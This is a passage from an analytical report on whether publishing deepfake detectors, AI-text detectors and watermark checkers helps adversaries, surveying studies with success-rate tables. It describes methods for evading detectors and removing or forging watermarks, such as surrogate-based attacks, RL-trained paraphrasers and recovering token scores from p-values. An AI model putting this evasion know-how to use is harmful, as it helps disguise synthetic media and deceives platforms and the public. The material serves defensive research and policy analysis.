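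They also made a single pattern that an adversary can add to every frame of any video. The version they built on the best surrogate evaded each of the other three detectors at least 75% of the time, although it was easier to see. People who couldn't run the attack themselves could download and use a pattern like this.

Two recent studies report very different rates of transfer. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested three attacks on five face detectors. DUMB is a scheme that describes how an attacker's data and model differ from the defender's. *MIG-COW* (Seo and Jung, 2026) describes an entry to AADD-2025, a contest in which teams tried to fool detectors they had not seen. The table compares their results with those of the other transfer studies, counting an attack as successful if the detector got the altered item wrong.

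| Attack | Full access | No access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues, basic | 100% | 38% (average of 12 pairs) | 62 points |
| Neekhara and colleagues, robust to cropping and resizing | 100% | 61% (average of 12 pairs) | 39 points |
| Serrano and colleagues, strongest attack, familiar data | 99.6% | 89.8% | 10 points |
| Mamede and colleagues, first attack | 99.8% | 7.2% | 93 points |
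| Mamede and colleagues, second attack | 99.96% | 19.5% | 80 points |
| Seo and Jung | 99.96% | 7.2% (different detectors) | 93 points |

Attackers with full access to a detector succeed at almost the same rate in every experiment, so how much a release helps them depends almost entirely on how often they would succeed without it. Publishing the weights adds little if the figure from Serrano and colleagues is typical, but secrecy prevents most evasion if the contest result is typical. The low transfer rate of Seo and Jung's entry was not simply due to a weak team, since the entry had the best overall score in the contest.

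The choice of surrogate explains some of the spread. All five detectors in the DUMB study were trained on the same dataset, FaceForensics++, so each was a good stand-in for the others. It is also unclear whether the study's success rates exclude images the detectors already misclassified. Mamede and colleagues varied one factor at a time and found that attacks succeed much more often when the surrogate resembles the target. With their first attack, using the target's network design for the surrogate raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. With their second, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data added 19. A developer who starts from a public pretrained model, as many do, therefore gives adversaries some help even if the finished detector stays secret.

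The averages in the table describe an adversary who picks one surrogate blindly and tries once. Mamede and colleagues also counted how many fakes would pass if the adversary always used whichever surrogate and attack worked on each image. They excluded surrogates with the target's network design and those whose training data included all of the target's fakes. The success rate was still 64.5%.

They present this as an upper bound, because an adversary without feedback cannot know which version will work. An adversary with access to verdicts could find out by submitting every version, which in this study would take at most 80 queries per image. For these detectors, success rates were about 7% to 20% with one blind attempt, up to 64.5% with verdicts and many surrogates, and nearly 100% with the weights. This comes closest to measuring all three levels of access on the same detectors. However,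 few adversaries would train dozens of surrogates, and most of the detectors were trained on only one kind of fake. Those detectors averaged an AUC of 0.93 on the kind they were trained on, but the average for all 60 detectors on a mixture of kinds was 0.75.

An adversary can also design one alteration to beat several surrogates at once. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) did this with seven image detectors, holding out each one in turn and attacking the other six. The held-out detectors had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.99 on unaltered images, and between 0.02 and 0.36 after the attack. Attacks with full access to the detector lowered the AUC to 0.05 or below for all seven. Random noise of the same size had little effect, so the drop came from using the surrogates' gradients, not from a general loss of image quality.

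Five detectors that other teams had trained independently resisted the attack better, but not reliably. Three fell to AUCs between 0.56 and 0.67, and the other two fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and from 0.93 to 0.34. Eddoubi and colleagues also altered the real photographs to make them look synthetic, so these drops overstate how well altered fakes alone would evade detection. Changes of this strength also measurably degraded the images, and the team did not compress them afterwards.

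In one of their examples, the commercial service Sightengine rated a fake news picture from 2023, which had briefly affected the stock market, as fake with 70% confidence. After the team added noise calculated using a published academic detector, Sightengine rated the picture as real with 91% confidence. This is a single image, but it illustrates how publishing one detector can help adversaries evade others whose owners published nothing, an effect that the formula for added evasion leaves out. Each further release probably matters less, because adversaries already have many surrogates to choose from.

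### Evasion without added noise

In *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors without adding noise, by changing the content of fake faces, for example by adding a smile or lipstick. They used a surrogate detector's score to guide the generator and a second measure to preserve image quality. The adversary had no access to the eight target detectors, which had all been trained on ordinary images from the same generator.

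With the most effective surrogate, the eight detectors caught between 12% and 88% fewer of the fakes than before the attack, and five of them caught more than 70% fewer. The detector that did worst relies on regular patterns in an image's frequencies. The altered faces no longer showed those patterns, even though the surrogate had not been designed to detect them. In that respect the attack made the fakes more like real photographs, so retraining the detector on the same patterns might not help. At the prices of the time, ten dollars of computing produced about 840 altered faces.

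Abdullah and colleagues did not test full access, so their study gives no estimate of what releasing the eight detectors would have added. They built their surrogate from general-purpose image models that anyone can download, plus some real and generated faces, so withholding every deepfake detector would not have stopped them.

### Audio

There is less evidence on audio. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth in a series of contests on detecting fake speech, and the first to include adversarial attacks. Contributors developed their fakes using surrogate detectors, and these fakes badly weakened the performance of the organisers' baseline systems. The contestants' detectors did substantially better. The contest therefore confirms that practising on surrogates works for speech and that defenders can respond, but it does not show how much more the attackers could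 have done with the weights of the contestants' detectors.

Fooling one kind of system can leave traces that another kind detects. *Malacopula* (2024) describes an attack on speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. The altered speech fooled several verification systems, including some that were not used to train the attack, but it sounded worse, and a separate deepfake detector still caught it. The test was run under controlled conditions, and the attack was not designed to evade the deepfake detector. An adversary who also had that detector could try to fool both kinds of system.

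### Training detectors on altered fakes

Defenders reply that these experiments mostly attack detectors that were not prepared for it. The usual preparation is adversarial training, in which the developer alters fakes, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data. Serrano and colleagues compared eleven versions of this training, and in each one altered images made up 20% of the training set. The most varied version used three attacks and all five detectors as surrogates.

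On familiar data, it cut the average success rate from 85.7% to 5.2% when the surrogate had the same design as the target, and from 68.7% to 6.2% when the designs differed. The gains were smaller against attacks left out of training. When the team trained on two attacks and tested on the third, 30% to 36% of attacks still succeeded against a detector of the same design as the surrogate. On Celeb-DF, a dataset that none of the detectors had trained on, success rates rose slightly, to about 57%, even with the most varied version. Training on one simple attack alone raised the success rate there from 53% to 66%.

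Abdullah and colleagues had more encouraging results when defending against their content-changing attack. They retrained three detectors on altered faces and let the adversary retrain the surrogate on the same faces. The loss in detection caused by the attack fell from 47% to 3% for one detector, from 12% to 1% for another, and from 41% to 16% for the third. A new detector, built on a general-purpose model trained on a larger set of images, lost less than half a percent without retraining on altered faces. An adversary could also use that model as a surrogate because it was public, but a software incompatibility kept the team from testing this.

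On unaltered media, the most varied training in the study by Serrano and colleagues lowered the average AUC only slightly on familiar data, from 95.4% to 94.3%, and raised it from 79.8% to 82.9% on Celeb-DF. Detection could still have worsened at the very low false-positive rates that large platforms need, which an average AUC might not show.

These results are less reassuring about release than they look, because neither team attacked a retrained detector using its own weights. Serrano and colleagues made their test attacks using the original detectors, so their figures apply to a developer who publishes one version, retrains it and keeps the new version private. Abdullah and colleagues gave the adversary no access at all. Carlini and Farid doubted that adversarial training would give detectors much protection against an attacker who has the weights, since it gives only limited protection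 to ordinary image classifiers.

If they are right, adversarial training makes publishing the weights more helpful to attackers. Suppose it cuts evasion from 60% to 10% for attackers without access to the detector but leaves it at 95% for those with full access. The detector is much better while it stays private, but releasing it now adds 85 percentage points of evasion instead of 35. The training reduces the evasion added by release only if it also works against attackers who have the retrained weights.

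## Generators trained to satisfy detectors

An adversary can use a detector to train a generator instead of altering finished fakes. Altering a fake usually helps only that fake evade detection, but training changes the generator's weights, so every later output benefits, including those made by people who download the generator and know nothing about the detector.

### How a score becomes a reward

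In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score, called a reward, for each one, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reward comes from a detector, the generator gets a higher reward for outputs that the detector classifies as authentic.

Most recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same request. Suppose a generator makes four pictures of a street market, and a detector puts the chances that they are real at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.4, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.16, which gives −1.3, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.3. Training then makes pictures like the last two more likely and pictures like the first two less likely. In an older method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the detector scores two outputs for the same request,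 and the generator learns to favour the one with the better score.

Both methods can work from the detector's score, without its weights. A pass/fail verdict is less useful, because when every output in a group fails, they all get the same reward and the generator learns nothing from them. If only 1.5% of outputs pass at the start, about 89% of groups of eight contain no passing output.

Query limits also work differently here, because a generator needs the detector only during training and can then write any number of texts without another query. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, trained text generators against commercial detectors with about 10,000 pairs of texts, or 20,000 scores. The score-based attack on face-swap videos needed about 650,000 queries for a single ten-second clip.

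A generator rewarded only for evading a detector will exploit any flaw in it, even if the output becomes bad. Researchers therefore add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, or a second reward for doing what the user asked. When Nicks and colleagues set the penalty very low, their generator reduced the AUC of the commercial detector GPTZero to 0.06, but the generated text was nonsense. For example, the generator continued the opening of a neuroimaging abstract with text about two lost British Army battalions at Singapore.

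### Realism or evasion?

Even developers who don't want to deceive anyone have a reason to train against detectors, because they want their pictures to look real. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the smooth skin and oily sheen that make AI portraits recognizable. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open-source image generator, using rewards from two detectors developed in earlier research. Forensic-Chat checks visible content, such as skin, hands and blurred backgrounds. OmniAID checks for unusual frequencies and noise, which viewers rarely notice. A third reward kept the pictures faithful to the prompt.

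They also scored the results with two systems they had kept out of training. Effort is another artifact detector, and GPT-5 is a general-purpose OpenAI model, which they prompted to look for common flaws. In a separate test, GPT-5 chose the more realistic of a generated picture and a real photograph. The table gives the average scores, where 100 means certainly real, and the percentage of comparisons that the generated picture won. FLUX-Krea and SRPO are rival generators also designed for realism, FLUX-Krea using hand-picked images and SRPO using human preferences.

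| Generator | Forensic-Chat (reward) | OmniAID (reward) | Effort (held out) | GPT-5 (held out) | Wins against photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 40.91 | 21.32 | 14.85 | 43.03 | 12.61% |
| FLUX-Krea | 57.10 | 32.44 | 18.42 | 79.44 | 37.60% |
| SRPO | 64.14 | 40.09 | 24.73 | 81.29 | 40.70% |
| RealGen | 70.59 | 37.85 | 31.71 | 92.79 | 43.41% |
| RealGen, with a model that rewrites prompts | 80.84 | 47.20 | 38.35 | 96.73 | 50.15% |

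Ye and colleagues conclude from the held-out scores that the generator learned realism in general, not just how to score well on two detectors. An experiment with other rewards supports this conclusion. When they rewarded FLUX.1-dev with PickScore or HPSv2.1, which predict what people will like, Effort's score fell to 12.75 and 11.46, and GPT-5's barely changed. These rewards pushed the generator towards cartoonish or artistic pictures.

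The held-out results are less consistent than that conclusion suggests. RealGen's pictures nearly passed as real with GPT-5, but Effort still rated the average one about twice as likely to be fake as real. This may be because training removed most visible flaws but left many of the traces that an artifact detector measures. The comparison with photographs does not independently confirm the conclusion, because GPT-5 was the judge there too. The averages also do not show what share of pictures evade detection. An average of 32 could mean that about a third of the pictures pass easily, or that every picture scores 32 and none passes.

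Comparing RealGen in the table with SRPO, which did not train against a detector, also gives a rough estimate of what the detector reward added. On Effort, RealGen beat the original generator by about 17 points but SRPO by only 7. SRPO scored slightly better than RealGen on OmniAID, one of RealGen's reward detectors, but on a second set of prompts RealGen led SRPO by nearly nine points on both reward detectors. Some of RealGen's gains may also come from an earlier training stage, in which it learned from real photographs.

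Training a generator for realism without using a detector can also make its pictures harder to detect. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary version of the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one that its developer had fine-tuned on high-quality images to produce more photographic pictures. Both versions used the same prompts and settings, and most detectors did substantially worse on pictures from the fine-tuned one.

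RealGen also probably did not depend on anyone releasing a detector. Ye and colleagues do not say whether the weights of Forensic-Chat and OmniAID were public, but members of the team had helped to develop both. One of them was also the lead author of Effort, the held-out detector, which was therefore not entirely unrelated to the others. RealGen shows what a detector reward can do for people who have a good detector, but it does not show that the detector had to be public.

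### Developers with their own detectors

LongCat-Image, a generator that the Chinese company Meituan released in December 2025, is a clearer case. According to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), even a small share of AI-made images in the training data gave the generator's pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture, so the developers built an internal detector to filter AI-made images out. Then, during reinforcement learning, they used several reward models that they had also developed themselves. One detected AI images, and the others scored distortion, human preference and legible text.

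Withholding every public detector would not have stopped Meituan from training its generator with a detector reward. A company that trains an image generator already has a large collection of photographs and can make unlimited synthetic images, which is all it needs to build a detector. It also has a reason to build one, because it needs clean training data. Meituan then released the generator and the training code, so other people can benefit from the detector reward without having a detector. The student and the propagandist in the example from Leibowicz and colleagues benefited in the same way, but from public detectors.

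A smaller team can build a cruder reward from a general-purpose model. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a public model that answers questions about images. The model is asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the probability that it answers "no". Such a model judges what is visible, so training against it probably does less to hide low-level traces than training against a specialised artifact detector.

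Keeping a particular detector secret can still protect it, since Effort's low scores for RealGen suggest that evasion learned from other detectors transfers only partly. But publishing the detector would let a developer add it to the rewards used to train a generator. Effort's weights are now public, and Cao and colleagues used them in their tests.

### Which text detectors make useful rewards

More researchers have tested detector rewards on text, usually with more held-out detectors. In the best-known early work, Nicks and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, to evade a detector that OpenAI had published. Less than a day of training reduced the detector's AUC from 0.84 to 0.63, and the generator became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text.

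Nicks and colleagues' results for the commercial detector Originality show how releasing one detector can affect another. Training a generator directly on Originality's scores reduced the detector's AUC from 0.99 to 0.62. Training only on OpenAI's published detector, without querying Originality, still reduced it to 0.69. Nicks and colleagues suggest that this is because both detectors build on similar language models. The effect carried over less to Winston, another commercial detector, whose AUC fell from 0.53 to 0.20 when the generator trained on its scores, but only to 0.46 when the generator trained on OpenAI's detector.

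A year later, published detectors looked much less useful to adversaries. *AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) trained six versions of a small model to paraphrase AI-generated text, each with a reward from a different detector. Two detectors were open-source, and four were commercial services that returned a score. The paper then tested each version on 300 short news texts that AI models had rewritten. The last column shows how often the paraphrases passed the commercial detectors that had not supplied the reward.

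| Source of the reward | Type | Evasion of that detector | Average evasion of other commercial detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrasing | – | – | 10% |
| OpenAI | Open-source | 96% | 4% |
| HelloSimpleAI | Open-source | 98% | 27% |
| Sapling | Commercial | 98% | 50% |
| GPTZero | Commercial | 92% | 81% |
| Winston | Commercial | 100% | 84% |
| Originality | Commercial | 94% | 95% |

OpenAI's detector had missed every one of these texts before any paraphrasing, so its scores gave the generator little to learn from. Originality had caught every text, and the generator trained on its scores evaded the other commercial detectors about 95% of the time. In this experiment, a strong detector offered through a query service helped the generator far more than weak detectors with published weights.

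Text altered to evade one detector was sometimes easier for another to catch. OpenAI's detector missed all the original texts but caught about 81% of them after a paraphraser trained against GPTZero had rewritten them. An adversary who does not know which detector a platform uses could therefore make their text easier to detect by training against the wrong one.

David and Gervais also trained a version without a detector reward, and it evaded the six detectors 65% of the time on average. The version trained with a reward from Originality averaged 95%, so the reward seems to have added about 30 percentage points. The rate rose from 18% to 94% against Originality, but only from 82% to 84% against GPTZero. These figures do not measure the effect of training alone, because the system wrote eight paraphrases of each passage and kept the one with the best detector score. It is unclear whether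 the version without a detector reward also used this selection step. The paper's abstract also gives a lower range of success rates, 78.6% to 96.2%, than its table does.

In *Residuals of Humanity*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) describe SHADE, their entry in a 2026 contest. They could not query the detectors their generator had to beat, so they built a surrogate from the published design of mdok, one of the best detectors in the previous year's contest. The surrogate used a smaller language model than mdok and was trained on public data. Before training against the surrogate, the generator fooled it with one of 66 texts. After training, the generator fooled it with 65 when allowed to make up to ten attempts at each text and check them against the surrogate, and with 39 when allowed one attempt.

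The evasion transferred only partly. The two versions Tommasel and Rodriguez entered in the contest came sixth and seventh against the unseen detectors. They think the generator may have learned to exploit their surrogate in particular. In this case, publishing a detector's design and training data let others build a copy that was easy to beat, but beating the copy did not guarantee success against newer detectors.

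### What the text loses

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a paraphrasing model using scores from OpenAI's detector and Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. They held out two other detectors, Binoculars and MAGE, for testing. They measured detection at a false-positive rate of 1% and included a plain paraphrase for comparison, which many earlier studies did not do. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each detector caught.

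| Detector | Role in training | Original text | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reward | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Reward | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | Held out | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | Held out | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Average | | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

By these figures, the detector reward added an average of 26 percentage points of evasion over a plain paraphrase, and 63 points against MAGE, which was not used in training. But StealthRL damaged the text much more than the plain paraphrase did. A language model that compared each paraphrase with its original rated StealthRL's quality 2.5 out of 5, against 3.8 for the plain paraphrase. On an automatic test of whether the original and the paraphrase implied each other, scored from 0 to 1, StealthRL got 0.32 and the plain paraphrase got 0.97. Some of the added evasion therefore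 came from changing what the text said, so the 26 points overstate what the detector scores contributed.

An adversary who accepts that much damage could use a simpler method that needs no detector, replacing letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets. When Ranganath and Ramesh tried this, detectors caught only 3.4% of the texts on average, nearly as few as with StealthRL, though the quality was even lower, at 2.0 out of 5. A detector's operator can undo the substitution by converting the characters back, but can't repair a bad paraphrase that way.

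StealthRL's output also still differed from human writing. Binoculars' AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.055, which means that it usually rated the paraphrased AI text as more human than text by real people. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.945, which, by Sadasivan and colleagues' bound, requires a total variation distance of at least 0.67 between the two kinds of text. A retrained detector could therefore still find a large difference, although the existing detectors caught almost nothing at their existing thresholds.

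SHADE's output changed similarly. The generator's texts shrank from an average of 551 words to 374, used a narrower vocabulary and repeated more phrases. When Tommasel and Rodriguez removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, full training produced text that kept repeating the same tokens.

Defenders can look for features that this kind of training doesn't change. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) responds to Nicks and colleagues with StyleDetect, a detector based on the small habits of style that distinguish one human author from another. The paper argues that these habits still reveal text from models trained to evade other detectors. But an adversary can train for style as well. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) used preference training to shift how models write, and detectors' performance fell by between 5 and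 35 percentage points on average. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the MAGE detector caught 99% of one set of AI texts before this training and less than 20% afterwards.

The damage to meaning may also shrink as methods improve. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) requires paraphrases to stay similar to the original, whereas StealthRL gave similarity only a small reward. It reports strong evasion under this constraint on several detectors and datasets, though the attack was still strongest against the detector that supplied the reward. The paper acknowledges that its similarity measure, which compares words in context, can miss a change of meaning.

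### Training against a detector to improve it

The owner of a detector can use the same loop for defence. RADAR, a 2023 text system described briefly in *DAMAGE* (2025), trained a detector and a paraphraser against each other to make the detector more robust. Cao and colleagues' method, PROBE, does something similar for images. It uses the detector to steer a generator towards pictures that the detector wrongly classifies as real, with a penalty that keeps the pictures realistic. The detector is then retrained on those pictures, as in adversarial training.

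PROBE passes the detector's gradients back to the generator. This requires full access to the detector, which its owner always has. Cao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on real and on synthetic images, where guessing gives 50%. Across seven benchmarks, a detector built on the network ResNet-50 improved from 63.5% to 78.1%, and a stronger one built on DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, improved from 87.4% to 93.9%. Both gains came from probing a single generator but extended to images from many others.

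Extra training data explains less than half of PROBE's improvement. On five of the benchmarks, adding ordinary pictures from the same generator raised the ResNet-50 detector's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. Adding pictures with adversarial noise in their pixels raised it by 7.7 points, and PROBE raised it by 13.1. Finding the difficult pictures and retraining the detector took about 31 hours on one graphics processor, so a university laboratory could use the method.

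Cao and colleagues repeated the search with three different detectors and found that the pictures that were difficult for each one largely overlapped. Using all three to find these pictures improved the retrained detector by less than one further point. A defender can therefore use one detector to find most of the weaknesses that several share. An adversary who trains a generator against one public detector could exploit the same overlap.

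The improved detectors still have gaps. On images from FLUX, the generator family that RealGen came from, the DINOv2 detector's balanced accuracy rose from 49.3% to only 66.8%. The benchmarks also test the detectors on unfamiliar generators, but none of those generators had been trained against the improved versions. A second round of probing and retraining added 1.3 percentage points for the ResNet-50 detector and a third added 0.7, but those gains were on the same benchmarks, so they do not show how the detector would fare against an adversary who starts the loop again. Cao and colleagues have published their code and models, so anyone can now try to train a generator against the improved detectors.

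## Public checkers for watermarks

Someone trying to beat an artifact detector wants only to make a fake pass as real, but a watermark detector has to withstand both removal and forgery of the watermark. A forger could make a defamatory text look like the work of a company's model, or add an AI watermark to a genuine photograph of abuse so that people dismiss it. Releasing a detector can affect removal and forgery very differently. Milis and colleagues have measured both for text.

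### How a keyed text watermark works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. A keyed watermark replaces that draw with one that only looks random. The green-list watermark does this by raising the probabilities of some tokens, which slightly changes how the model writes. Milis and colleagues mainly tested Gumbel-max, which Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022 and which leaves the probabilities unchanged on average.

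For each candidate token, Gumbel-max feeds a secret key, the candidate and the few tokens before it into a function that returns a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. If p is the probability that the model gives a candidate, the generator writes the candidate with the highest value of

r^(1/p).

Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 0.6 and "large" a probability of 0.4, and r is 0.5 for "big" and 0.8 for "large". The two values are then 0.31 and 0.57, so the generator writes "large". Different preceding words or a different key would give different values of r. Over many draws, the generator still writes "big" 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

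To check a text, the detector uses the key to recompute r for every token in it and adds up the scores

−ln(1 − r).

A person without the key chooses words regardless of r, so their tokens score 1 on average. The generator favors tokens with high r, so its tokens score higher on average when more than one candidate is plausible. The average is 1.5 with two equally likely candidates and about 2.1 with four. A token with a probability of 1 still scores only 1 on average, which is why predictable text carries a weak watermark. For 360 tokens of human writing, the total should be about 360, give or take 19. A total above 422 would occur by chance in fewer than one such text in a thousand, so a detector can use 422 as its threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.001.

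### What access adds to removal and forgery

Milis and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, to write watermarked answers to 1,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of open-ended questions and human answers from Reddit. The answers averaged 360 tokens, and the detector's false-positive rate was 0.001. Removal attacks started from these answers, and forgery attacks from human-written ones. In both, the adversary could either use a smaller language model to rephrase the whole text or replace up to a tenth of the words. An adversary with full access could use every token's score to guide each choice of word, while one with verdict access could only keep trying until the verdict changed.

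The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Gumbel-max with a single key.

| Attack | No access | Verdict access | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by word edits | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by word edits | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

Rephrasing often removes the watermark even when the adversary cannot query the detector, because almost any change of wording weakens the signal. An adversary who can see the detector's verdict also knows when to stop rephrasing. Forgery almost never succeeds by chance, and a verdict alone doesn't show a forger which edits would help. With full access to the detector, forgery by word edits went from a negligible threat to working on more than half of the texts.

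A forger who can see the detector's verdicts can still reword a text until it triggers a false alarm. Each rewording changes the values of r, so each new version has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering the detector. About 693 independent versions would give the forger an even chance of success. A modest limit on queries would make this slow but would hardly affect someone removing a watermark, who needs only one query for each paraphrase they try.

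The pattern was similar for three other watermarks, one using Gumbel-max with two keys and two using green lists. Across all four, access to verdicts raised the success rate of removal by rephrasing by 4 to 11 percentage points, removal by word edits by up to 6 points, and forgery by less than one point. Full access was dangerous in every case, but the most effective attack varied. Against the single-key green-list watermark, forgery by rephrasing succeeded 78.6% of the time, while forgery by word edits succeeded only 1.3% of the time.

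How much evasion detector access adds also depends on how good the adversary's paraphraser is. The figures above are for Qwen2.5-3B, which is from the same family as the generator. Without access to the detector, this model removed the two-key Gumbel-max watermark from 82.0% of texts. Two other small open models, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, removed it from 98.5% and 99.1%, although they also changed the text more. An adversary who uses one of these two models has almost nothing to gain from a detector. Access is most useful to someone who has to keep the text nearly intact.

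### Why a p-value reveals so much

A service could publish a p-value for the whole text and keep the token scores private. This protects less than it seems to, because the p-value for a text of known length depends only on the total score.

Suppose a 200-token text has a total score of 250, which gives a p-value of about 0.00048. If an adversary deletes the last token, the p-value rises to about 0.00073. Anyone who knows the method can convert the p-values back into totals of 250 and 247, so the deleted token must have scored 3. Repeating this for other tokens shows which ones contribute most to the watermark score.

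Deleting a word from the middle gives a rougher estimate because r depended on the three preceding tokens in this experiment, so the deletion also changed the scores of the three tokens after it. When rephrasing, the adversary can avoid this by testing each new word at the end of the text so far. The method takes at least twice as many queries as reading the token scores directly, which makes query limits more effective. Milis and colleagues rely on this arithmetic and do not report separate success rates for score access.

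### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues propose releasing only part of the watermark, an idea that Hartung and Girod applied to video in 1997. The generator chooses at random between two keys for each token, so each key accounts for about half of the signal. The provider publishes a detector that uses one key, keeps the other key private, and uses both in its own detector.

An adversary who relies on the public detector can see only the public half of the signal, so changes that target that half should leave the two halves out of balance. To test for this, the provider subtracts each token's private score from its public score and adds up the differences. In an untouched text, the two keys are interchangeable, so each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose four tokens have differences of 2, 1, 3 and 2, for a total of 8. There are 16 ways to give these numbers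 plus or minus signs, and only one produces a total of 8 or more, so the chance of such an imbalance is 1 in 16. A real text has hundreds of tokens, so the provider estimates the chance from 50,000 random choices of signs.

The provider first checks the text with both keys. If it finds no watermark, it looks for a weak public half, which suggests removal. If it finds a watermark, it looks for a public half that is too strong, which suggests forgery. The table shows how often attacks fooled the public detector and how often they fooled both of the provider's private tests.

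| Attack | Access to the public half | Fooled the public detector | Fooled the private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | None | 92.3% | 81.7% |
| Removal by rephrasing | Full | 100% | 63.4% |
| Removal, editing a tenth of the words | None | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| Removal, editing a tenth of the words | Full | 99.8% | 32.4% |
| Removal, editing a fifth of the words | None | 62.5% | 26.9% |
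| Removal, editing a fifth of the words | Full | 99.9% | 2.9% |
| Forgery, editing a tenth of the words | Full | 56.3% | 18.4% |
| Forgery, editing a fifth of the words | Full | 99.3% | 18.8% |

Heavy use of the public detector backfires. An adversary who uses it to guide edits to a fifth of the words evades it almost every time, but the edits leave such a large imbalance between the two halves that the private tests catch 97% of the attempts. Plain rephrasing weakens both halves equally and leaves no imbalance. The defence is less effective against light edits, where guidance from the public detector still raises the adversary's success rate from 6.7% to 32.4%.

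The defence also does worse against adversaries who know about the imbalance test, because they can push the public score far enough to influence the provider's combined score but stop before the two halves differ too much. A careful forger who could edit up to a fifth of the words fooled the private tests on 44.7% of texts, compared with 18.8% for one who ignored the defence. The rate fell to 28.8% when the careful forger pushed the public score further. Careful removal by rephrasing succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 81.7% for rephrasing without access, and damaged the text only slightly more.

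The inventors of the defence designed these attacks, so a determined forger might do better than 44.7%. But careful forgery requires token scores or a p-value. With verdicts alone, forgery depends on luck. When adversaries used only verdicts to guide word edits that removed the watermark, they fooled the private tests less often than unguided editing with the same word limit, because they stopped as soon as the public verdict changed, while the combined signal was still strong. An adversary who kept editing beyond that point did slightly better than unguided editing that caused the same amount of damage.

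The private tests protect only the provider and anyone it trusts with them. A newsroom that has only the public detector would miss nearly every text whose watermark was removed using the detector's token scores. Full access raised the share of lightly edited texts that fooled the public detector from 31.7% to 99.8%, while access to verdicts alone raised it only to 35.7%. Splitting the signal between two keys also weakens the public detector for honest use. It missed 9.0% of untouched watermarked texts, compared with 1.7% for the two keys together.

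The imbalance test can also lead the provider to wrongly conclude that a person's own writing is AI text with its watermark removed. If each test wrongly flags one in a thousand unwatermarked texts, about two in a thousand would trigger at least one test.

Four of the five authors list Meta as an affiliation, and the defence builds on TextSeal, a text watermark from Meta. Meta therefore has an interest in the conclusion that providers can safely release half of a watermark. The results were similar with two other small generators, and the split also worked with green-list and SynthID-Text watermarks. But all the experiments concern text, where a key produces a separate score for each token.

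### SynthID and other image watermarks

Most recent image watermarks use a neural network to read the signal, and anyone with its weights can attack it as they would an artifact detector. The success rates for text therefore do not apply to images.

*SynthID-Image* describes the attacks that Google considered when designing its image watermark. An adversary might try to remove or forge the watermark, alter the message it carries, copy the encoder or decoder, or extract a secret key. These attacks are easier with access to the weights, many queries, or pairs of images that differ only in whether they have the watermark. Google keeps the system proprietary and aims to make attacks without the weights too expensive to carry out at scale, which it considers more achievable than stopping a determined adversary who has the weights.

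The Google team expects that if a provider published its decoder, watermarks would become so easy to remove that preventing removal would no longer be a realistic goal. Forgery would then become the greater concern. Attackers could also use the open decoder as a surrogate for attacking private watermarks from the same family. The provider could update its decoder after an attack, but images already in circulation would still carry the old watermark. To further protect against forgery, the team suggests accepting a watermark only if the image also matches a stored fingerprint of something the generator produced. Forgers would not have access to the stored fingerprints, just as they would not have access to the private half of a text key.

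Keeping the decoder private does not stop removal. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine removal methods on 20 images from Imagen 3, a Google image generator. Eight of the methods, including two of the paper's own, removed the SynthID watermark from all 20 images. These methods broadly use other image models to reconstruct or subtly alter the picture, which disturbs the hidden signal. The ninth method, which passes the image through a simple compression network, removed the watermark from none. Google had specifically tested SynthID against this type of attack.

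The team designed its attack for an adversary who cannot query the watermark detector, and used the verification feature in Google's Gemini app only to score the results. All eight methods succeeded on every image tested, so a public checker could not have raised their success rate on these images. The sample is small, but a method that succeeds on 20 out of 20 images probably has a true success rate above 86%. The test does not cover forgery.

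A checker could still help an adversary preserve the image. The methods that worked differed widely in how much they damaged the pictures, and Cao, Li and colleagues found that a milder version of their own attack also removed the watermark every time. Instead of guessing how mild an attack can be, an adversary with a checker can start gently and strengthen the attack only until the watermark disappears, as in the paraphrasing experiments.

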